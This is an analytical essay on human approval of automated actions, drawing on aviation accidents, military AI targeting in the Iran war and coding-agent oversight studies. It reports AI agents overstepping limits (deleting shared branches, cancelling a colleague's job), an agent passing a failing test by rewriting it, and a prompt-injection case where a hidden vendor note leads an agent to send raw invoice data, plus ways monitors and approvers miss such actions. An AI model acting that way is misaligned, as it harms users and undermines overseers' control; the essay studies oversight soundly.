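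The skipped approval was therefore the clearest missed chance to prevent the turn, though seeking it might not have worked. Both pilots were overloaded, and the first officer, who had never flown to Cali, was relying on a captain who had landed there 13 times. The first officer might have approved the entry without checking it.

A second check would have helped less with the mountains, because the map display showed no terrain. It also left out beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them. About 20 seconds before the terrain warning, the captain suggested going direct to Rozo and the first officer said "OK." This time they discussed the change first and had the right beacon in mind. The exchange probably made little difference, because they had already been flying back toward the runway for about a minute and a half. Still, two pilots could have checked that course carefully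 on the map and approved it without seeing the ridge in the way. The approach chart marked high points with dots and elevations, and the flight plan warned of critical terrain during the descent, but the crew had little time left to study either.

The readback did not reveal the misunderstanding because the captain and the controller heard each other correctly but understood the clearance differently. Aeronautica Civil considered the captain's readback technically correct, since it included the report at Tulua. The captain thought the clearance allowed the flight to go straight to Cali, while the controller still expected it to pass Tulua first. Without radar, the controller could not see where the aircraft went.

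The Colombian authority's findings, which the FAA also publishes, list four probable causes, all concerning the pilots' planning, awareness and use of automation. They list the software that dropped the intermediate fixes and the mismatch between chart and computer names only as contributing factors. That ranking seems a little hard on the crew, since the loss of Tulua was already confusing them about the approach before anyone typed R.

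Boeing had already developed a software change that kept the intermediate fixes on the display, but the accident aircraft did not have it. In October 1996, the US National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to require that capability on all aircraft with flight management systems. It also wanted pilots to verify the identity and coordinates of every fix the computer generated, and charts to show terrain graphically.

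## Approval latency: what waiting costs and how it is reduced

Before the turn at Cali, the crew could have compared the pending route with the chart in a few seconds, but whoever pressed EXEC did so without making that comparison. *Approval latency* is the time between a proposal being ready and the decision on it taking effect. It has three consecutive parts: *notice time*, until the approver realizes that something is waiting; *review time*, until they decide; and *time to resume*, until the action starts.

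Only review time can improve the decision, so the other two parts of the delay can be cut with almost no harm to it. The cuts can be large. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These messages were warnings rather than requests for approval, but the crews learned of the threat sooner without having to think faster.

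The harm from waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. A target may drive away, and an airliner in cruise covers about eight nautical miles every minute. A coding agent's files usually stay the same while it waits, so the main loss is the user's time. Latency doesn't include the several minutes the approver may then need to get back into the work the prompt interrupted.

### Twenty prompts or one plan

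Suppose a job has *n* steps. Let *a* be the time it takes the reviewer to notice a request, *r* the time to review one step, and *s* the time to resume work. Under action approval, the total wait is *n*(*a* + *r* + *s*). Under plan approval, it is *a* + *R* + *s*, where *R* is the time to review the whole plan.

In a hypothetical 20-step workflow with an approval prompt at each step, the user takes 15 seconds to notice each prompt and 10 to review it, and work takes another 5 to resume. The prompts take ten minutes in total, but the user spends only 200 seconds of that reviewing. If the user instead approved the whole plan once and took three minutes to read it, approval would take 3 minutes 20 seconds, including the time to notice the request and resume work. The user could spend 9 minutes 40 seconds reading the plan before approving it took as long as answering the prompts.

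The difference is far larger if the user walks away. This table uses the same invented figures. Each step takes the agent one minute, and the absent user leaves for an hour right after the first approval.

| Arrangement | Decisions | Total waiting if the user stays | Steps finished when an absent user returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every step | 20 | 10 min | 1 |
| A prompt for every five steps | 4 | 4 min 40 s | 5 |
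| One plan | 1 | 3 min 20 s | 20 |

With a prompt for every step, the second prompt appears after a minute and goes unanswered for 59 minutes. A user who checks every half hour and answers only the prompt on the screen would need about ten hours to finish the job. Plan approval helps only users who leave after approving the plan. If the plan appears two minutes after the user has gone to lunch, no steps will be done when they return.

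Batching (the middle row) saves notice time and time to resume without shortening the review of any step. It works only if the agent can list its next five actions in advance, which it often can't do in an unfamiliar repository because the third action depends on what the second one finds.

The table also assumes that the agent gets every step right. If it misreads the task at step 3, a user who approves each step may catch the mistake there, but a user who approved the plan and left may come back to 18 wrong steps.

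### Where to put the checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off between interruptions and rework in *When Should Users Check?*. They began by watching eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, most of them went through the agent's record step by step from the start. They then told the agent how to fix the first mistake and waited while it redid the rest.

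The researchers built a model that puts a time on each part of this routine. Each step has a probability *p* of being right, and once a step goes wrong, all later steps count as wrong too. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*. The chance that the steps in between are all right is *p*^(*j*−*i*), and the chance that the first mistake is at step *m* is *p*^(*m*−*i*−1) × (1−*p*). If every step has the same *p* and the same timings, the expected time from there to the end of the job is:

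*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*^(*j*−*i*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m*−*i*−1) × (1−*p*) × [(*m*−*i*)*d* + *f* + (*j*−*m*+1)*e* + *V*(*m*−1)]

The sum runs over every possible position of the first mistake, from *m* = *i*+1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time to confirm at a checkpoint, *d* the time to inspect one step for a mistake, *f* the time to explain the fix and *e* the time the agent takes to redo one step. *V*(*k*) is the lowest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *k*. An algorithm starts at the last step, where a check is compulsory, and works backwards, finding for each position the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected total time.

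Each check takes time *c*, so frequent checks add delay, while rare checks mean longer searches for errors and more steps to redo. The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable each step is. If each step is right 90% of the time, a ten-step job comes out right only about 35% of the time. In a simulated 16-step image-editing job, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when *p* was 70% or lower, and only the final check when it was 99%. Because the model measures only time, its schedules are much better suited to jobs that are easy to redo than to jobs that delete files. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding losses other than time to the model and making checks compulsory for high-stakes actions.

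In a test with 48 people from a university community, each participant supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Most of the benefit came when the agent went wrong early, in which case the checks cut completion time by about 29%. They saved about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because users had to think only about the most recent steps.

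The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every run in the timed comparison contained a mistake, but at the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those. The experiment compared the schedule with checking at the end, so it doesn't show whether the schedule works better than approving a plan at the start. Each check came after its steps had run, so it could authorize only the steps that followed.

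Participants stayed at the screen throughout, so the time they took to notice a request added little to the delay. The model could include this time in *c*. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, checks were spaced further apart when confirmations took longer, which suggests that an agent should stop much less often for a user who takes ten minutes to answer than for one who is watching.

### Deciding earlier, or closer to the action

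Armed forces avoid much of the wait by deciding before the moment of action. The crew on a planned mission takes off with engagement authority, and an on-call mission waits only for its condition to be met. The review for either may take days, but nobody sits idle because other crews are carrying out earlier orders. A developer who runs several agents at once gets a similar benefit, since one agent can wait at a prompt for ten minutes while the developer works with another.

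But circumstances can change after an early decision, so crews look again before they attack. Similarly, an agent working from an hour-old plan could check that the branches it is about to delete have no new commits.

Delegating approval downward reduces the time spent getting an approver's attention and relaying the decision. An officer in the operations center who is already watching the video can speak directly to the crew, so most of the remaining latency is review. For coding agents, the delegate is often a rule or a second model, which receives each request immediately at any hour. Requests outside the delegate's limits still have to wait for a higher-level approver.

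### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes even a nearby approver is too slow. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon one will come dangerously close. Typically 15 to 35 seconds before that point, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb" or "descend." If both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

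Pilots should start to respond to a collision-avoidance advisory within about five seconds, without asking the air traffic controller first. They follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and tell the controller when they can. A radio exchange could use up most of the time available, so aviation authorities decided years in advance that pilots should act without waiting for approval.

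In 2002 it was still partly unsettled whether pilots should follow a controller or TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, when the two conflicted. On the night of July 1, a controller saw a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter converging near Überlingen in southern Germany and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to climb on the Tupolev and an advisory to descend on the freighter. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the freighter's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Later rules stated explicitly that the TCAS advisory takes priority.

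This kind of advance authority suits a narrow class of actions. A resolution advisory covers one type of danger, calls for a simple maneuver that pilots have practiced, and lasts less than a minute. A company might reasonably give an agent similar standing permission to revoke any of its access keys that the agent finds posted publicly. Revoking the wrong key is a nuisance, but strangers could use the exposed key during an hour's wait for approval.

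### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

Staff can also prepare proposals faster. This does not reduce approval latency, which is measured from the moment a proposal is ready, but it changes how many proposals reach the approver and how quickly they arrive.

The US military's main software for this is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that cutting the time from detection to destruction from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software works. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone pictures with a yellow box. A user selects one, compares the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result,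 all in one interface.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work had needed eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project that produced Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff.

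Maven can therefore shorten approval latency as well as preparation. If the approver sees the target and orders the strike on the same screen, notice time and time to resume should both fall, and review time should make up a larger share of the total.

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, drew attention to this speed. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and settled at 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, gave a slightly lower first-day figure of 900, with running totals of 1,200 after two days and 1,700 after three, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

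A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and 300 to 500 a day is one every three to five minutes. It is tempting to conclude that an officer had 86 seconds to consider each target on the first day. That would follow only if one person reviewed all the targets, one after another, during those same 24 hours. If 20 people had shared the work around the clock, each target could have had almost 29 minutes. (The 20 is invented, since the military has not said how many people approved targets.)

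Much of the review also happened before the war. CSIS attributes the first day's strikes to a long-standing target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on interviews with former officials and others, reports that military lawyers scrutinize that list and that reviewers would normally look at its targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The interval between strikes depends largely on how many aircraft and missiles commanders send at once, so they could study a list for a month and then have forces hit all of it in an hour.

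The later slowdown fits this explanation, since fast software didn't remove all the limits on the air campaign's pace. The think tank's assessment cites aircraft maintenance and crew rest, and says the military probably added targets more slowly as the original list ran out, because each new one takes time to identify, validate and develop.

### Whether faster preparation leaves judgment intact

None of this shows that the reviews were long enough. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports both statements.

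Cukor's rough percentages show how the claim could be true. Of every 100 minutes, 97 were spent gathering data and 3 analyzing it. Software that made the job ten times as fast could save all 90 minutes on gathering and leave the analysis unchanged. But an anonymous intelligence official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If those gains multiply, 100 minutes shrink to two, which is less than the analysis alone used to take, so the analysis must also have become faster or less thorough.

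Approvers may feel the pressure sooner than analysts, because relieving analysts of data gathering doesn't give the commander more time to review proposals. If the same staff can produce ten times as many proposals and the number of approvers stays the same, either the proposals wait in a queue or each gets about a tenth of the attention it had before.

Critics think this is already happening. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small." *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, questions whether human deliberation has sped up along with the targeting cycle. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human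 approval may not be enough to ensure control. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a Chatham House researcher who fears that approval could become reflexive, "a mere formality." These worries are reasonable, but neither the critics nor the defenders give a measured review time.

The most closely examined case is the strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. US forces believed the site was a naval base. O'Connor reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 182. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list over many years, not AI. CNN's sources later described a more direct conflict between speed and review. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed database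 warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets.

If that account is right, the software flagged the problem and commanders chose not to take the time to check the intelligence again. The strike is therefore weak evidence that Maven's speed by itself damages judgment, but better evidence that an organization may not use the time it saves for review. O'Connor notes, however, that other reports list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

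An organization could use automation to speed up checking. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But the military already had fewer people for this work. The Pentagon's center for preventing civilian casualties went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026).

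Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without that check, nobody can tell whether faster tools make the results better or worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Cohen's sources said the usual in-depth intelligence review of the Minab strike had not begun by early July. As of late November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own investigation.

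## Informed approval: what the approver is able to detect

A longer review of the Minab target would have helped only if the reviewers had looked at something that showed a school. An approval is *informed* if the information displayed and the time available would have let the approver notice what was wrong with the proposal. This depends more on the approver's situation than on their effort. A careless approver ignores evidence on the screen, but even an attentive one may read every word and still approve blindly because nothing there reveals the fault.

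If harmful and harmless proposals look identical to the approver, someone who blocks 10% of the harmless ones will block only 10% of the harmful ones. A stricter approver stops more harm only by stopping the same share of useful work. To do better, the approver needs a visible difference between the two, and enough time and knowledge to recognize it. At Cali the difference was visible in the pending route, but nobody checked the route.

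A display that informs one person can be useless to another. An experienced developer may recognize that a command will delete data on a shared server, while a new user may not be able to tell what the command does.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well pilots could judge what their automation proposed to do. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. They worked under management by consent, so they could refuse a proposed action. Each descent contained a different planted conflict, and the researchers varied the time pressure and display design.

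An earlier paper by Olson and Sarter, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), defines the conflicts. In a *goal conflict*, the instruction itself is wrong for the situation. In an *implementation conflict*, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect or want. Only the impossible descent and the deleted altitude limits in this table come from Olson's work. The other examples are illustrations.

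| Conflict | In the cockpit | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal: it clashes with another rule | Fly faster than the legal limit at that altitude | Publish test results that a contract keeps confidential |
| Impossible goal: it doesn't fit the current state | "Descend" to an altitude above the aircraft | Delete a branch that no longer exists |
| Implementation does less than expected | The new route loads without its speed limit | A function gets a new name, but the code that calls it keeps the old one |
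| Implementation does more than expected | A change of runway also deletes altitude limits | A cleanup of local branches also deletes shared ones |
| Implementation differs from what was expected | The descent starts much later than the pilot planned | The agent fixes a failing test by rewriting the test |

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

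Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), an Air Force paper that draws on Olson's doctoral research, describes how pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved away from scanning all their instruments. Instead, they decide what should happen next and look at the indications that would confirm it. This gives them a chance to notice when the automation does less than expected, because an indication is missing, but their checks don't reveal when it does everything expected and something else as well.

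Olson gives the example of a 757 pilot changing the landing runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the flight management computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the controller has only moved the flight to a parallel runway, the limits still apply, and the controller expects the crew to meet them. A pilot who checks for the new runway will find it on the screen, but Olson reports that pilots quite often don't realize the limits have gone.

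Putting the missing information somewhere in the cockpit may not be enough. In a simulator study from Olson's doctoral work, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it. Olson blames the layout, a cluttered display of similar-looking numbers. To open the right page, a pilot must first suspect that something is wrong and then remember where to look, because the computer shows only a small part of its data at once.

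Automatic data entry made some errors harder to catch. Pilots have to read an altitude to type it, but not when a system loads data link clearances straight into the aircraft's computer and autopilot panel. With automatic loading, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed unexpectedly, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

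Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were less likely to detect inappropriate behavior by the data link automation than pilots with either fewer or more hours. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet seen enough on the job to make up for it.

Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also examined trust. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, which makes sense because someone who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. More surprisingly, pilots with low trust in the automation were also worse at detecting conflicts. Perhaps they had used the automation less and were less able to predict what it would do, though this is a guess. In any case, distrusting the automation in general doesn't help a pilot choose which page to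 open.

A study with thirty pilots and eight scenarios cannot establish a detection rate for ordinary flying. Every descent contained a conflict, so a pilot who caught one had good reason to look for the next. Conflicts are rare in normal operations, and pilots might miss an even larger share of them there.

### "Clean up old branches" as an implementation conflict

The user in Anthropic's branch-deletion incident had a reasonable goal, but the agent's implementation caused harm because the deletion reached the shared server. If the agent had first written a plan with the line "identify stale branches and delete them," the plan would have matched the request, and the user could have approved it. That approval would have been uninformed however carefully the user read the plan, because it didn't mention the server.

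A permission prompt that shows the command comes closer to informed approval. In Git, the program that manages branches, `git branch -D old-login` deletes a local branch, while `git push origin --delete old-login` deletes one on the server. The user can see which command will run but has to know the difference, and the word "push" doesn't suggest deletion. If the command contains a pattern instead of a list of names, even an expert can't be sure which branches it will match.

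A better prompt might read: "Delete 14 branches from the shared server. Nine belong to other people. Three contain work that exists nowhere else." (The numbers are invented.) Someone who has never used Git could spot the problem in a few seconds.

The agent might not be able to write that prompt accurately, though. Anthropic lists honest mistakes about an action's "blast radius," or how much it will affect, among the reasons agents do dangerous things. For example, an agent may mistake a shared branch for its own and then describe deleting it as harmless. The facts in the prompt therefore need to come from software that looks up the branches' location and owners itself.

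Another incident from the same log would be hard for an approver to catch even with the exact command on screen. A user told an agent to "cancel my job," meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Few users remember their job's identifier, so an approval prompt to cancel a colleague's job would look much like one to cancel their own.

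An automated approver can also be badly informed. The second model in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the results of those calls so that hostile text in them can't influence its decision. If the user never specified which job to act on, the model can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation for the extra protection.

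Anthropic examined dangerous actions the model had let through and found that in most cases the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned overwriting the branch's history on the server. Because the model had the relevant facts in these cases, a better display of the command alone would probably not have helped.

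### Minab and the facts beneath a proposal

A proposal can also have an acceptable goal and a suitable method but rest on false or incomplete information. Olson cites an experiment in which a flight planning aid did not account for where dangerous weather was heading, and pilots often followed its risky suggestions.

At Minab, US forces meant to strike a naval base. Signs that part of the site had changed were available for years. According to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying American coverage, adds that images from 2018 show brightly colored walls and a soccer field. US intelligence analysts spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system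 not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

A reviewer who relied on the main database would therefore have seen a consistent description of a military site. As Albergotti points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison. Without it, even a careful reviewer could have approved the target.

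This fits with the database warnings that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed. A warning that a record is old doesn't reveal that the building is a school, but it is a good reason to get a new picture before approving a strike. If the sources are right, the record didn't show the school, and the commanders chose not to look beyond it.

The most recent reported findings date from September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline overstates this by naming only AI.

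In the Chinese report's more detailed account of the overreliance, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about potential targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, some staff may have taken the lack of a flag to mean that the information was current, when nobody had checked it.

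That is the best-supported claim about AI's role, but it rests on officials' accounts of a document the public hasn't seen. These accounts do not establish that a model selected the school, or that the strike would not have happened without AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It described Anthropic's Claude as helping Maven identify points of interest without directly creating targets, but The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report traces the school to one of Claude's suggestions.

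Responsibility for the strike itself is much clearer. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) says a US military investigation had already concluded, in preliminary findings, that the United States attacked the school. More than four months after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame. Lawmakers then demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official quoted by the TV station KEYT said the findings had reached Central Command in April, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers.

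### What people notice in an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people reviewed a language-model agent's plans for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

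Three of the six plans were flawed. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan and between 81% and 97% trusted each sound one, so their trust had very little to do with a plan's quality.

These figures make the participants' judgment look a little worse than it was. He et al. rated the credit card plan as imperfect, but the agent still produced the correct result in more than 70% of runs without edits, so trusting the plan was not foolish. The currency plan is a cleaner test. It put the user's two requested transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Every run failed when participants could not edit the plan, yet 80% to 89% of those participants trusted it.

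The currency plan reads well as English, so to see the fault, participants had to remember from the tutorial how the agent would convert the text into actions. Like the pilots, they had to predict what the automation would do with a seemingly sound instruction.

Participants who could edit the plans did not become better at judging them, though they engaged with the task, since 104 of 121 edited at least one. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged correct plans. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded in 89% to 95% of runs with the original plan, but in only 75% to 82% when participants could change it.

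On the travel task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, even when its plan was correct. Participants could not catch this mistake by reviewing the plan, because the agent made it later, while carrying the plan out. Runs succeeded 22% to 23% of the time when participants checked the individual actions, compared with 3% to 6% when nobody did.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the failure rates are out of date. People's difficulty in telling a plausible plan from a correct one may have changed less. It could even have grown, if newer models make fewer mistakes but write their flawed plans just as fluently.

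### Displays that change the decision

In a more recent experiment, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of displaying the same request. Each of the 80 volunteers used one display to approve or deny 12 proposed actions, half of which were harmful.

In one scenario, the user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

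| What the display showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

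If a display contained no useful evidence, people would approve harmful and harmless actions at the same rate. The gap between the two approval rates was about 37 percentage points with the short description and about 62 with the last display. Most of the improvement came from adding information.

The last display quotes the user's restriction word for word and states plainly what the action would do. For the auditor, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction. Each statement links to the events that support it.

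Whether this arrangement works better than a complete log is uncertain. After adjustment, reviewers' approval rate for harmful actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with it, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each display. Overall, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions even with the best display.

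A summary of consequences can also mislead. The participants saw correct statements, but in practice software has to produce them and can make mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software on 120 points where the next action would break the user's rules. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. In the seven missed cases, the summary would probably have reassured a reviewer who relied on it. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong. They cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but raised their false confidence.

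The pilots' results suggest giving the most prominent place to anything the approver did not ask for. For example, when a pilot changes the runway, a message could warn that the change will delete five altitude limits. Olson recommends drawing attention to important changes with color, brightness or sound. He also recommends using a picture instead of a column of numbers when pilots must combine several values, as they do for a descent path. Programmers have a close equivalent, the *diff*, which marks every added and removed line. It is excellent for edits to code, but a shell command has no diff unless someone builds a preview of its effects.

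Software practitioners seem to want much the same things. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An approver who sees only the command can rarely judge all three.

The approval screen should show the age of the data separately. Git, for example, keeps a local record of the branches on the server and updates it only when told to. An agent that judges a branch "old" from last week's record may delete work a colleague added yesterday. A line such as "server last checked six days ago" would alert the user, and refreshing the record takes seconds. A target record could likewise show the date of its latest image and when an analyst last confirmed the building's use.

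The software should also distinguish "checked and current" from "not checked." The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues similarly reports "unknown" when its evidence is incomplete, instead of treating the action as safe. Some staff using Maven apparently needed that distinction. None of the experiments described here varied the age of the data, so it remains untested how many approvers would act on a date.

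The consequence display gave reviewers better evidence than the short description, but they spent about twice as long on each decision, and their self-rated workload rose from 27.3 to 43.0. The extra effort seems reasonable before an agent deletes a colleague's branches, but few people would accept it before every routine command. The fuller display makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people.

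## Rubber-stamping: when approval carries no information

An approval prompt can contain everything needed to spot a dangerous command and still fail because the approver clicks yes without using that information. *Rubber-stamping* means approving in a way that hardly depends on whether the proposal is good or bad. People do it out of boredom, out of deference to the machine, or because a superior told them to. Rubber-stamping can be measured without knowing the motive, because the definition depends only on how decisions vary with the quality of proposals.

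The measurement needs two numbers. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous proposals the approver lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless ones the approver blocks. Together they determine how much an approval should reassure anyone:

odds of danger after approval = odds before × [miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The multiplier in brackets is the chance that a bad proposal is approved divided by the chance that a good one is. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous. An approver who lets through 10% of the dangerous commands and 95% of the harmless ones has a multiplier of about 0.11, and only about one in 940 of the commands they approve is dangerous. With a multiplier of 1, the figure stays at one in 100, so approval gives no information about whether a command is dangerous.

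### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March it had reported 93%. The company thinks a rate that high suggests many users are clicking reflexively. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't establish it, because most prompts are for routine commands that should be approved.

Suppose 2 of 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands. A user who approves 97% of the prompts rejects 30, and those 30 might include both dangerous ones. Another user who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but will most likely approve both dangerous ones. A user who made no mistakes would reject only the 2 dangerous ones and approve 99.8%, the highest rate of the three.

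The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have stopped reading, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. Donald Rumsfeld's approval of every high-casualty strike referred to him in 2003 is ambiguous in the same way. Both cases lack a miss rate, the share of bad proposals that were approved, and measuring it requires knowing which proposals were bad.

### One swapped prompt

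Anthropic tested whether people would catch a bad proposal by planting one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the command could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their answers to permission prompts.

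Just 143 of the 1,053 blocked the command, or 13.6%. They did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. (Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic did not publish how often they approved harmless ones, and the nearest substitute is the 97% approval rate from ordinary use. Dividing 86.4 by 97 gives 0.89, the factor by which approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous. If 10 in every 1,000 commands were dangerous before review, about 9 in every 1,000 approved commands would still be dangerous.

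The two percentages come from different populations, and paid testers might approve harmless prompts more often or less often than people at their own desks. The conclusion about approvals still holds. Even if the testers approved every harmless prompt, the multiplier would be 0.864, so an approval can cut the odds of danger by at most 13.6%. After 50 prompts, it can cut them by at most about 5%.

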